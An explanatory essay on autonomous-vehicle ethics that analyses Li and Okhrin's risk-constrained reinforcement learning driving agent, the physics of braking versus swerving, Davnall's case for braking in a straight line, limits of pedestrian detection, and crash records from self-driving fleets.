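The car weighs 20 times as much as the pedestrian, so the pedestrian's speed changes 20 times as much in a collision. Li and Okhrin chose to treat all road users equally in the risk formulas, but pedestrians' lower mass still gives them more protection. With these coefficients, halving the car's speed cuts the harm by about three-quarters, so slowing down near people reduces the risk even if the chance of a collision stays the same.

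### Estimating the chance of a collision

To calculate P, Li and Okhrin's program compares the car's planned path, which extends up to two seconds ahead, with the expected path of each nearby road user. A neural network predicts the positions of other vehicles and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. For pedestrians and cyclists, the program uses their recorded paths with random noise added.

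The program draws a rectangle around the car and another around the other road user, each at its expected position. If the rectangles never overlap, the probability is zero. If they do, the probability is

P = e^(−D²/2)

where D is the distance between the two positions, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. (The paper writes this as a chi-squared probability, which reduces to the same expression in two dimensions.) The program then takes the highest risk at any point on the path.

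This is quick to compute, but it is a poor estimate of the chance of contact when a car passes close to someone. Imagine a car 1.8 metres wide alongside a cyclist 0.6 metres wide. They touch if their centre lines are less than 1.2 metres apart. If the cyclist's sideways position is uncertain by a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the formula compares with the true chance of contact as follows:

| Expected distance between centre lines | Probability from the formula | True chance of contact |
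|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| 1.3 m | 0 | 0.42 |

In the second row, the car is predicted to clear the cyclist by 10 centimetres. A small wobble would cause a collision, yet the calculated risk is zero. The error is less serious for a path that runs straight through someone, because the positions coincide at some point and P rises to nearly 1. But close passes are one of the main ways cars endanger cyclists, and an agent trained on this number has little incentive to leave more room than it takes to keep the rectangles apart.

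### Three principles for sharing risk

Once every road user has a risk, the designer still has to decide which distribution is best. Li and Okhrin combine three principles in the cost that the agent should keep low:

J = ω_B J_B + ω_E J_E + ω_M J_M

- J_B is the average risk. They call this the Bayes principle.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two road users, which they call the equality principle.
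- J_M is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power of at least 1. This is the maximin principle, and it ignores how likely the harm is.

The ω terms are weights. To see how the average and equality principles interact, suppose that a car can take one of two paths past three people:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to first person | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Risk to second person | 0.10 | 0.06 |
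| Risk to third person | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Total risk | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Average difference (J_E) | 0.053 | 0.013 |
| J_B + J_E | 0.113 | 0.080 |

With equal weights on these two principles, path B scores better, although its total risk is higher and two of the three people are worse off. This holds as long as equality has more than one-sixth of the weight of average risk. Many people would accept this result, because the highest risk that anyone faces falls from 0.10 to 0.08.

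The same formula can favour making somebody worse off even when nobody benefits. If two people face risks of 0.02 and 0.06, the formula adds the average, 0.04, to the difference, 0.04, for a cost of 0.08. Raising the first person's risk to 0.06 removes the difference and lowers the cost to 0.06. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The same fault made de Moura and colleagues' egalitarian car accelerate towards two pedestrians. The maximin principle would not prevent it if the worst possible collision were equally severe on both paths.

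Maximin, by contrast, is meant to stop the agent from discounting a catastrophe because it is unlikely. With the invented coefficients above, a collision with a pedestrian at 10 metres per second has a harm of 0.45 whether its probability is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Li and Okhrin found that costs were close to zero most of the time, so this term presumably applies only when the program predicts an overlap. The agent can then reduce it only by slowing down or avoiding the overlap.

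The cost function omits two of Geisslinger and colleagues' considerations. It doesn't account for responsibility, so a driver who runs a red light counts as much as the pedestrian he endangers. It also doesn't limit the risk to any one person.

### Driving under a limit

The agent earns rewards for keeping to a desired speed, making progress and avoiding jerky movements. It gains 25 points for reaching its destination. It loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road.

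Li and Okhrin could have subtracted the risk cost from these points, but then they would have had to decide how many points a unit of risk is worth. They used constrained reinforcement learning instead, which keeps the reward and the cost separate and places a limit on the cost:

maximise expected reward, subject to D ≤ η

D is the expected sum of the costs over a journey, with later costs discounted, and η is the limit. To enforce it, the training algorithm maximises

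expected reward − λ(D − η)

and keeps adjusting λ, which works like a price on risk. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose that the limit is 0.6, that fast driving earns a reward of 30 at a cost of 0.9, and that cautious driving earns 28 at a cost of 0.5. When λ is 2, fast driving scores 29.4 and cautious driving 28.2, so the agent drives fast. That breaks the limit, so λ goes up. Once it passes 5, cautious driving scores higher.

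The designer no longer has to guess how much weight to give risk, which is an advantage over most of the earlier experiments, where the weights were fixed. But choosing η is still a moral decision, and a hard one, because a discounted sum of risks, differences and worst harms does not correspond to a familiar measure such as injuries per million kilometres.

The limit also applies to an average across journeys. If nine journeys each score 0.1 and a tenth scores 5.0, the average is 0.59, so the agent complies with a limit of 0.6 despite creating great danger on the tenth. A limit on the risk to each person, like the one in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, would protect the people on that road better.

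The agent outputs a target speed, a target position across the road and a time in which to reach them, rather than pedal commands or a choice among victims. A separate planner computes a smooth path, and two conventional controllers follow it. The agent receives the relative position and speed of the eight nearest vehicles and of the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. These inputs leave out age, gender and every other personal feature, so the agent cannot discriminate by them directly. They also leave out size and mass, so the agent has no direct way to tell a lorry from a small car, although the harm formula distinguishes between them.

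### Replaying rare dangerous moments

Nearly every moment in recorded traffic is safe, so an agent that learned from all of them equally would have little chance to learn what raises the risk. Li and Okhrin therefore used prioritised replay, in which the program stores past moments in a memory and practises more often on those where its predictions were most wrong.

Each moment has two prediction errors, δ_r for the reward and δ_c for the cost. Its priority is

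p = ω_r|δ_r| + ω_c|δ_c|

The weights add up to 1, and the larger error gets the larger weight. They depend on the ratio of the reward error to the cost error, which the program keeps between 0.2 and 5. In a near miss with a reward error of 0.5 and a cost error of 2, the ratio is 0.25 and the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the priority is 1.7. In a quiet moment with errors of 0.1 and 0.02, the priority is about 0.09. At full prioritisation, the agent would practise on the near miss about 20 times as often.

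The extra practice on near misses could have taught the agent that they are common. To prevent this, the program gives each repeated example less influence, and by the end of training the correction fully offsets the repetition. The mix of training scenes changed the moral threshold in Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting, so a correction like this can affect an agent's moral choices as well as how efficiently it learns.

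Prioritised replay seems to have helped the agent stay within its cost limit. With the limit set at 1.0, all the agents reached similar rewards in training, but only the complete agent settled within it. Agents without prioritised replay, or without the network's memory of the previous few moments, did not consistently stay under the limit.

### Selfish and ethical driving in 75 unseen scenes

The scenes came from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings of real traffic in six American cities. Li and Okhrin replayed them in the MetaDrive simulator, using 1,300 scenes to train the agents and 75 others to test them. Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps, each a tenth of a second long.

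They trained the agent in two modes. In ethical mode, the cost was the combination of the three principles. In selfish mode, it was only the average risk to the agent's own car. They also trained a standard agent with no risk cost at all. At the strictest limit, 0.6, the average risks in the unseen scenes were:

| | Risk to others | Risk to the agent's own car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
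| Selfish mode | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Ethical mode | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

The ethical agent imposed 82 per cent less risk on others than the standard agent did. The selfish agent took no account of risk to others but still achieved about nine-tenths of that reduction, imposing 75 per cent less risk than the standard agent.

This makes sense for collisions between cars. If two cars of equal mass collide, the formula gives both the same harm, so a selfish agent has as much reason to avoid the crash as one that considers everybody. This changes when a car hits a pedestrian. In the example of the 1,500 kg car, the pedestrian's harm is 0.45 and the car's is 0.02, so a selfish agent has almost no safety reason to avoid the collision. Only its ordinary reward, with the 15-point penalty, discourages it. The results for pedestrians and cyclists therefore matter most for ethics,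 but the averages combine them with the results for cars.

The remaining gap between 0.099 and 0.071 is hard to interpret. The spreads are more than twice as large as the difference. If they describe variation among 75 independent scenes, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors and may well be real, but if they describe variation among a handful of training runs, it could easily be chance. The ethical agent did have the lower figure at all three limits:

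| Risk to others | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish mode | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.119 ± 0.116 |
| Ethical mode | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.088 ± 0.088 | 0.099 ± 0.076 |

Tightening the limit reduced the risk in ethical mode. In selfish mode, the risk to others rose when the limit fell from 1.0 to 0.75, although Li and Okhrin write that tightening the limit reduced the risk in both modes.

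When trained on the ethical cost, the two incomplete agents imposed more risk on others than in selfish mode in five of six comparisons across the three limits. At the strictest limit, for instance, the agent without the network memory scored 0.213 for risk to others in ethical mode and 0.158 in selfish mode. Li and Okhrin attribute this to ineffective training, which is plausible, since those agents had trouble meeting their limit. Even so, a cost function designed to protect others can leave them in more danger if the agent learns it badly.

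Another problem with comparing the modes is that both had the same numerical limit, but on different quantities. The selfish cost is an average of risks to one car. The ethical cost adds a term for inequality and a term for the worst harm, which isn't multiplied by any probability. Unless the weights cancel this out, the same driving will have a higher ethical cost, and a limit of 0.6 will require more caution in ethical mode. That could explain why the ethical agent's own car was also safer than the selfish agent's at the two stricter limits, since a selfish agent already within its limit has no incentive to make itself any safer. Li and Okhrin instead see the result as evidence that cooperative driving benefits everyone. A fairer test would adjust the two limits until both agents completed their journeys equally fast, and then compare the risk to pedestrians and cyclists.

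### Testing with the same formula

Li and Okhrin measured success mainly by the risk formula they had used to train the agent. The standard agent was trained without that formula, so it was bound to score worse. The large gap shows that the risk-trained agent learned to lower the calculated risk in unfamiliar scenes, which passes a version of the unseen-scene test. Whether it would injure fewer people depends on how well the formula predicts injuries, and the close pass suggests that it sometimes predicts them badly.

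Li and Okhrin also recorded time to collision, the seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or path. They counted a moment as undesirable if the time to collision with another vehicle was below 2 seconds and the risk to others was above 0.25. The standard agent had the most such moments, and the ethical agent had only three isolated ones. This check is somewhat more independent, although half of the definition reuses the risk formula.

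Time to collision also does not account for how closely a car passes someone. In one scene, the car is following a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard agent starts with a time to collision of 3.2 seconds. It steers slightly to one side, so the two paths no longer meet and the time to collision becomes infinite. It then overtakes with an uncomfortably small gap. The ethical agent stays behind the cyclist, and the risk it imposes never rises above about 0.1.

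In another scene, the car and an oncoming vehicle are both about to turn left at a junction without a protected signal. All the agents gave way, but the standard agent kept moving forward until the time to collision was 0.4 seconds and the risk to others was 0.7. The ethical agent kept the risk lower than any other agent did. There was no collision in either case. These scenes are more persuasive than the averages because a reader can judge the driving without trusting the formula. But Li and Okhrin selected them as illustrations, so they cannot show how often the ethical agent drives this well.

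### Perfect perception and recorded people

Li and Okhrin assume that the car's perception system reliably tells it exactly where everyone is and how fast they are moving. A real car might miss a pedestrian behind a parked van, and the policy would then respond as if the road were clear, however strict the limit was in training. In their August text, they also leave the prediction of pedestrians' and cyclists' movements to future work. During training, the cost depended on where those people actually went, which no car on the road can know in advance.

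The recorded people were also responding to a different car. In a plain replay, a pedestrian who stepped back for the original vehicle does so again whatever the agent does, so an agent that speeds up will find that pedestrians reliably get out of its way. If the agent brakes for a cyclist, a recorded driver behind it may keep going and hit it, although a real driver would probably have braked. The agent could also learn, then, that braking for cyclists is dangerous.

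In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, a revised version of the same paper, Li and Okhrin (2025) describe the simulation as closed-loop, meaning that the agent's actions affect what it meets next. This description leaves open how much the recorded people respond to the car. If they mostly follow their recordings, they cannot return a courtesy, which would undermine the claim that considerate driving made the agent's own car safer through interaction with others. A simpler explanation is that a car that stays away from others collides with them less often.

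### From moral reasoning to cost signals

Li and Okhrin posted the paper on 19 August 2025 and revised it on 28 August and 7 November. In August, they subtitled it "Moral Reasoning in Autonomous Driving" and described an agent that "explicitly integrates moral considerations" with ordinary driving goals. In November, they replaced "moral reasoning" with "ethics-aware" in the title, and in the abstract they called the same combination of collision probability and harm "ethics-aware cost signals". They also claimed to reduce "risk to others" instead of "ethical risk". They dropped the statement that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first study of its kind, and now offer it as a reproducible benchmark.

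The new wording is more accurate, because the agent learns to keep a number below a limit and does not weigh reasons for or against an action. The moral content is in the harm formula, the three principles, their weights and the limit, all of which people chose.

The main result also changed. In the November abstract, Li and Okhrin report 25 to 45 per cent fewer conflicts at matched task success, across two benchmarks and five training runs with different random starting points. Measures of comfort stayed within 5 per cent. The August results showed a larger fall, 82 per cent, but in risk to others, which is a product of estimated probability and harm. A count of conflicts is easier to relate to real traffic. Matching task success also answers the objection that an agent can reduce almost any risk by driving very slowly or refusing to set off. The August results dealt with this only indirectly,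 through the similar total rewards in training.

### When the safest action breaks a rule

An agent trained to limit risk faces conflicts that forced-choice dilemmas leave out. The car behind the cyclist can wait, which delays its passengers and everyone behind them. It can squeeze past within its lane, which is quick but dangerous. On a quieter road, it could cross a solid center line and leave the cyclist plenty of room, which might be quick and safe but would break a traffic rule. Nobody has to die in any of these cases, and a car could face the choice several times on one journey.

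*Ethics of automated vehicles* considers when an automated car should be allowed to break traffic rules to reduce danger, using speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. The paper argues that current rules do not suit automated cars, but that writing a separate set for them would be inappropriate. It proposes building the car's aims into "ethical goal functions" within a hybrid AI system. These functions would have to specify how much extra safety justifies breaking a rule, which human drivers usually judge by common sense.

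Li and Okhrin's agent has very little of this built in. Its reward discourages driving the wrong way and leaving the road, but has no separate term for solid lines or signals. Leaving the road loses the agent 15 points and ends the journey, exactly as hitting a pedestrian does. If the car could avoid a pedestrian by mounting an empty pavement, then in the final tally only the risk limit would give the agent a reason to do so.

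## Whether a car could carry out the choice: braking, swerving and sensing

A car can avoid a pedestrian by swerving onto an empty pavement only if it can get there before hitting them. Similarly, in a forced-choice dilemma, the car can choose whom to hit only if it is too close to the people ahead to stop but far enough away to steer around them. If they are farther away, it can brake without hurting anyone. If they are closer, it will hit them whatever its policy is.

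### The room needed to stop and to swerve

A car at speed v that brakes with a constant deceleration a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so

braking distance = v² / 2a

To swerve, the car has to move sideways by a distance d before it reaches the obstacle. With a constant sideways acceleration a_lat, this takes √(2d/a_lat) seconds, during which the car is still travelling forward at v:

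swerving distance = v × √(2d / a_lat)

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance but only doubles the swerving distance. Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s², accelerate sideways at 6 m/s² and clear the people ahead by moving 2 metres, slightly more than its own width:

| Speed | Braking distance | Swerving distance | Gap in which the car can swerve but not stop | Highest impact speed in that gap if the car only brakes |
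|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 6.8 m | None | – |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 11.3 m | 0.7 m | 12 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 23.6 m | 15.9 m | 7.8 m | 40 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 22.7 m | 25.5 m | 73 km/h |

Below about 47 km/h, braking always takes less distance than swerving, so a car that is too close to stop is also too close to swerve. At 50 km/h, swerving takes 70 centimetres less than braking, so the car has a choice only if the people ahead come into view within that 70-centimetre range.

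Even then, braking does far less harm to each person hit than swerving does. A car that brakes in its lane hits the people ahead at 12 km/h or less, while a car that swerves without braking hits whoever is beside them at 50 km/h. With the invented coefficients used earlier for Li and Okhrin's harm formula, a pedestrian's harm is about 0.06 in the first collision and 0.78 in the second. About 12 people would have to be in the car's lane for swerving into one person to do less total harm. A casualty count that treats every collision as one death leaves out this difference in harm.

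At 100 km/h the gap is 25 metres long, and a car that brakes may still hit someone at a deadly speed. A real choice between victims is therefore much more likely on fast roads, but pedestrians are much rarer there.

### What the simple model leaves out

The formulas treat braking and steering separately, but both depend on the same tyres. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a paper on adapting a car's safety limits to road conditions, gives the standard constraint, known as the friction circle:

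√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

where a_x is the braking, a_y is the sideways acceleration, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the limit is 8 m/s², a car that steers at 6 m/s² has √(64 − 36), or about 5.3 m/s², left for braking. By doing both at 50 km/h, it can move 2 metres sideways in about 9.6 metres of road, and it will have slowed to 34 km/h by then. The gap grows to about 2.5 metres. But a car that only brakes would hit something 9.6 metres ahead at 23 km/h, so staying in lane still gives the slower impact.

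The car also has to straighten up. After a 2-metre swerve at full force, it is moving sideways at 4.9 metres per second and needs another 2 metres to stop that sideways motion. It ends up 4 metres to the side of its original path, which could be in the oncoming lane or against a shop front. If it has only 2 metres of space to the side, it must start to straighten halfway across. At 50 km/h, the car travels 16 metres forward during this swerve, and braking takes less distance at any speed up to about 67 km/h. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites an earlier calculation that either braking or steering alone would be acceptable up to a similar speed, 18.6 metres per second (67 km/h).

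Rain widens the gap between the distance the car needs to stop and the distance it needs to swerve. Braking distance is inversely proportional to grip, while swerving distance is inversely proportional only to its square root. On a wet road with 65 per cent of the grip of a dry one, the car needs 18.5 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 14.1 metres to swerve. However, the car is also more likely to skid in the wet.

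Real brakes take time to act. Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues included this delay in their simulations of a compact car in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*. The simulated brakes did nothing for 0.065 seconds, then built up to a deceleration of 10 m/s². From 50 km/h the car stopped in 13.2 metres, compared with 9.6 metres if the full braking force were instant. For the swerve, the car had to make a complete and stable lane change. Braking needed less room than steering below 30 km/h, and steering needed less above 60 km/h. Between those speeds, which one needed less room depended on how far sideways the car had to go.

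They also simulated pedestrians. When a car travelling at 50 km/h was about to hit a walking adult near the edge of its front, it could avoid the collision by steering as late as 11.3 metres away, but braking had to start by 13.2 metres. When an adult ran out at 8 km/h, steering failed at every speed, while braking prevented the collision up to 40 km/h. Steering failed partly because the system waited until the pedestrian was within a metre of the car's side, so that it would not swerve for people who were going to stop at the kerb. A real car would need a similar rule, which would delay its response.

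The car's computer also needs time to plan a path. *Dodging the Moose* (Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a real electric car against an obstacle that appears without warning. The planner works in steps of 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Planners of this type usually start from their previous path and improve it, but when something suddenly blocks that path, the search for a new one may not finish in time. The researchers therefore added a simpler planner, based on steering as hard as possible, to help when the main one fails. Comparing the victims on several paths would probably be harder than finding one clear path around a stationary object.

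### Davnall's case for braking in a straight line

The philosopher Rebecca Davnall uses the physics of tyres to argue that most of the debate about whom to hit is misplaced. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) imagines a well-maintained car that can either brake in a straight line or brake and swerve. It will hit something either way, but not another moving vehicle. She concludes that the car should always brake in a straight line.

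Davnall's argument starts from the tyres' limited grip. Grip used for turning is not available for braking, so a car that swerves hits things at a higher speed. If turning and braking together need more grip than the tyres have, the tyres start to slide, and sliding tyres usually grip less than rolling ones. The car may then spin and crash sideways, which is worse for the people inside. Davnall cites figures that put a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact at 3 per cent from the front and 25 per cent from the side. Speed matters even more for pedestrians, whose risk of death at 50 km/h is over five times as high as at 30 km/h.

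The options are therefore unlike the two tracks in Foot's example. Braking in lane gives a controlled stop with the lowest possible impact speed, while a swerving car could end up almost anywhere. Only a large difference between the people in the two paths could justify swerving, and the car would have to identify that difference. Davnall thinks it usually can't, because it cannot detect who is standing behind whom, estimate how frail they are, or predict whether a group of children will freeze, scatter or jump back onto the pavement. People can at least anticipate what a car braking in its lane will do.

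She adds that designers have to choose one policy for a whole production run, so they can't judge it by a single crash in which swerving would have worked out better.

The calculations above support her at town speeds, though she somewhat overstates how much steering reduces braking. She writes that the tyre has to bear the braking and turning forces "added together". Adding them would leave only 2 m/s² for braking in the earlier example, whereas the friction circle leaves 5.3 m/s².

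### Where braking in lane is the wrong answer

Davnall's argument is weaker at high speed. She writes that if an obstacle is so close that even perfect braking leaves an impact above 50 mph (80 km/h), any swerve sharp enough to avoid it would be "absurdly risky". But a car travelling at 130 km/h with an obstacle 50 metres ahead would still hit it at about 81 km/h under full braking. Moving 2 metres sideways in that distance takes a sideways acceleration of only 2.1 m/s², or 4.2 m/s² if the car also straightens up, and a dry road allows much more.

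Swerving a distance d sideways to avoid an obstacle at distance D takes 4d/D times as much grip as stopping before it, whatever the speed. A 2-metre swerve therefore needs less grip than stopping if the obstacle is more than 8 metres away, or more than 16 metres if the car also straightens up. In a simulation in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (Chen et al., 2023), a car travelling at 90 km/h steered to avoid hitting a slower vehicle 26 metres ahead, when it would have needed 42.3 metres to brake safely.

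Steering is also better when there is somewhere safe to go. Davnall's definition excludes this case, since both of her options end in a collision. But she also argues that even on an empty road with flat verges, a car should brake rather than steer around someone who steps out, because the verge may hide a bump or a ditch.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against extending the argument this far. It simulated a car approaching a truck that blocks a junction but leaves room to get past. Across 1,165 combinations of speed and warning time on a dry road, steering avoided 81 per cent of collisions and braking alone avoided 45 per cent. Steering also cut the average impact speed from 18.9 to about 9 km/h.

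Much of that advantage depended on time and space. When the warning was 0.7 seconds or less, steering avoided no more than 27 per cent of collisions. When the passage was narrow, steering through it never worked and braking worked half the time, although this comparison used only eight tests across two widths. The simulation also gives the car the position of everything around it, so the gain on a real road would probably be smaller.

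Davnall sets brake failure aside because it is rare and usually comes with warning, and a self-driving car should have itself serviced long before it happens. That is a good reason not to build a general policy around brake failure, but every scene on the Moral Machine website begins with failed brakes, so her solution does not answer the question its millions of visitors were asked. Brakes can also fail partially. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues, 2022) allows for this by giving the front and rear brakes an effectiveness between 0 and 1. With half its braking force, the car in the table would need 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and still only 11.3 metres to swerve, so the gap between the two distances would grow from 70 centimetres to nearly 13 metres.

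She leaves crashes between moving vehicles partly open. If a lorry is coming straight at the car, braking does little to reduce the lorry's momentum, and a swerve might save everyone in the car, depending on what the lorry does next. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put people in a driving simulator and sent an oncoming vehicle into their lane. Drivers reliably escaped when there was a fairly certain way out, but they hesitated and usually crashed when they could not tell where the other vehicle was heading. A trained policy would face the same uncertainty, because a swerve that works if the other driver keeps drifting can cause the collision if that driver steers back.

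Davnall's conclusion is most convincing for crashes with pedestrians at town speeds, which many of the training scenes depict. Mbrice and colleagues blocked their agent's braking output, so the agent could not have learned this conclusion.

### What the sensors can report

A casualty-minimising policy requires a count of the people in each path, and some policies also require each person's age or type of road user. Roff (2018) points out in *The folly of trolleys* that a self-driving car never has complete information of this kind. Its sensors have a limited range, objects block their view, and the scene changes while the computer processes the readings. The car therefore works with probabilities and keeps updating them as it drives.

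A car cannot reliably count pedestrians who are partly hidden. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector tested on recorded street scenes missed 3 per cent of fully visible pedestrians and 27 per cent of largely hidden ones. The paper proposes a score that shows when something is blocking the view of a pedestrian. The score correctly ranks a largely hidden pedestrian against a visible one about 89 per cent of the time. But computing it requires the pedestrian's location, so it cannot reveal someone the detector has missed.

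People in a crowd are harder to count because they hide one another. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) puts the resulting errors in a separate category from those caused by objects hiding people. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors and found that hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A parked car hides the lower body of a person standing behind it.

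The position of each person matters too, since at 50 km/h a difference of 70 centimetres can determine whether a swerve makes sense. *CLIFE* (2026) uses a roadside lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to scan the scene ten times a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between scans. Software can predict where everyone will be during that gap, but it can't predict that a pedestrian is about to change direction.

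Sensors can often tell a car from a person, but finer distinctions are harder. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), a roadside system classified 47 of 48 road users correctly. The exception was a cyclist who was riding straight towards the sensor and so had a narrow outline like a pedestrian's. A car would often approach a cyclist from that angle just before a head-on crash. The system also classified each road user by the label it had assigned for most of the tracking period, but a car in an emergency may have only a few frames. *CLIFE* reports that lidar returns were too sparse to distinguish scooter riders and wheelchair users reliably, so its researchers used cameras to label them.

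Age is probably the hardest trait to use. According to *VLM-VPI* (2026), current systems keep the same safety margins whatever a pedestrian's age, although children behave less predictably and older people walk more slowly. A car also has to detect a child before it can give the child priority. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), a comparison of eight detectors, found a miss rate 20.14 per cent higher for children than for adults. A car programmed to follow the Moral Machine's preference for sparing the young would therefore be more likely to miss a child than an adult.

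### How a hidden person can reverse the count

Crash dilemmas usually treat every collision as certain. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* criticises this because real manoeuvres change both the probability of a collision and its severity. Even if every collision is equally severe, uncertainty about who is in each path can change which path is expected to have fewer casualties.

Suppose the car detects three people ahead and two on the pavement to the left, so a simple count favours swerving left. Two of the people ahead each have a 90 per cent chance of still being in the car's path when it arrives. The third, near the edge, has only a 30 per cent chance. The two on the pavement are certain to be in its path if it swerves, and someone else may be standing behind them.

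Before looking, the car puts the chance of a third person on the pavement at 50 per cent. It detects nobody there, but it would miss a largely hidden person 27 per cent of the time. The chance that someone is there after all is

(0.5 × 0.27) / (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5) = 0.21

assuming the detector never reports a person who isn't there. The expected numbers are then:

| | Ahead | Left |
|---|---|---|
| People detected | 3 | 2 |
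| Expected number in the path | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.10 | 1 + 1 + 0.21 = 2.21 |

The car should now stay in its lane. If it had started with a 25 per cent chance of a hidden person instead of 50, the expected number of people on the left would be 2.08 and it should swerve. The decision therefore depends on a guess about how often people stand behind others on that pavement, which the sensors cannot measure in the last second. If the third person were completely hidden, looking would not change the expected number on the left from 2.5.

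An agent that receives only a headcount for each path cannot tell whether the pavement is in plain view or half hidden behind a van. It receives the same counts, three and two, in both scenes, so it has to make the same choice.

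## Crash records and self-driving fleets

How much these errors matter depends partly on how often a real car has to choose between victims, and nobody seems to have published a count. Researchers have coded large crash databases for many other things. The VVM Project, a German research programme on automated driving, checked 12,997 urban crashes involving passenger cars for 166 factors that make a situation more dangerous. It then estimated the human risk linked to each factor from how often people met it, how controllable the situation was and how severe the results were. These estimates help engineers decide which hazards to test, but they don't show what else each driver could have done.

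Police officers record what happened, so a researcher counting forced choices would have to reconstruct what else could have happened. For each crash, the researcher would pick a moment before the impact, work out which manoeuvres the road and tyres still allowed, and estimate whom each would have hurt. The crash would count as a forced choice if at least two manoeuvres were available, every one would have hurt someone, and the choice between them would have affected who was hurt.

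A researcher would count many more dilemmas in the same crashes by examining each one just before impact than by examining it a few seconds earlier. One second before impact, a driver may only be able to choose between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a cyclist, even though the same driver could have stopped three seconds before impact.

Recorded crashes show that drivers mostly brake just before a collision. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) divides a crash into four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, responding to the emergency, and colliding. In the real crashes it uses, vehicles decelerate increasingly hard as the collision approaches. The measure covers only forward motion, so some drivers may also have been steering.

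### Crash types in the self-driving records

American operators of self-driving cars have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The reports show what kinds of crashes the cars get into, but they have no field for what else the car could have done.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled 2,450 such incidents and used a large language model to sort them by crash type. The comparison with human drivers covers 2021 to 2024 and uses a national sample of police-reported crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the self-driving car was stationary at impact, and so rarely able to choose whom to hit, in 65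 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles.

Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for self-driving fleets than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. This category would include the crash in Millar's tunnel problem in which the car hits the wall to spare the child. In a slightly larger set of 2,653 incidents, operators' structured entries listed only 59 crashes into a fixed object, pole or tree, and most of those probably had nothing to do with sparing anyone. The model assigned the correct crash type in only 74 per cent of the cases that Jang could check, but its errors on single-vehicle crashes made the difference from human drivers look smaller than it was.

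Sideswipes are also relevant, because a car that swerves away from one hazard may hit the vehicle beside it. In slides from February, NHTSA (2026) counted 242 same-direction sideswipes involving a car with no safety driver. The automated car struck the other vehicle in 8 of them. Some or all of those 8 may have been ordinary bad lane changes.

The operators write the crash descriptions themselves, which is a reason for caution. Of 26 crashes in which the contact data marked the self-driving car as the striking vehicle, Jang's language model labeled it that way in only 7, apparently because the model followed the operator's wording. An operator's report could easily leave out a bad choice by the software.

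### 78 serious crashes, one by one

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. For the Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes involving its driverless cars between August 2025 and March 2026. Each crash caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
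|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

A forced choice is most plausible in the 12 crashes into a moving Waymo and the 4 unclear cases, which together make up about a fifth of the total. The article describes the Waymo avoiding one hazard by moving into the path of another in only one of those 16 cases. A dog ran into a road in Phoenix, the Waymo braked and moved into the right lane, and another vehicle hit it from behind. This was hardly a trolley problem, though it did involve a trade-off between danger to an animal and danger to people.

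Four of the 12 moving crashes began when an oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane. These are better candidates because Davnall's case for braking in a straight line is weakest there. The Machine Record, a registry of operators' reports, includes a later crash of this type, from September 2026, under the title *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. A speeding SUV in Los Angeles crossed three lanes against the direction of traffic, and the Waymo slowed to let it pass. The SUV hit the Waymo head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital with alleged serious injuries. The report does not record whether the Waymo had a clear path to either side or whether anyone was standing there.

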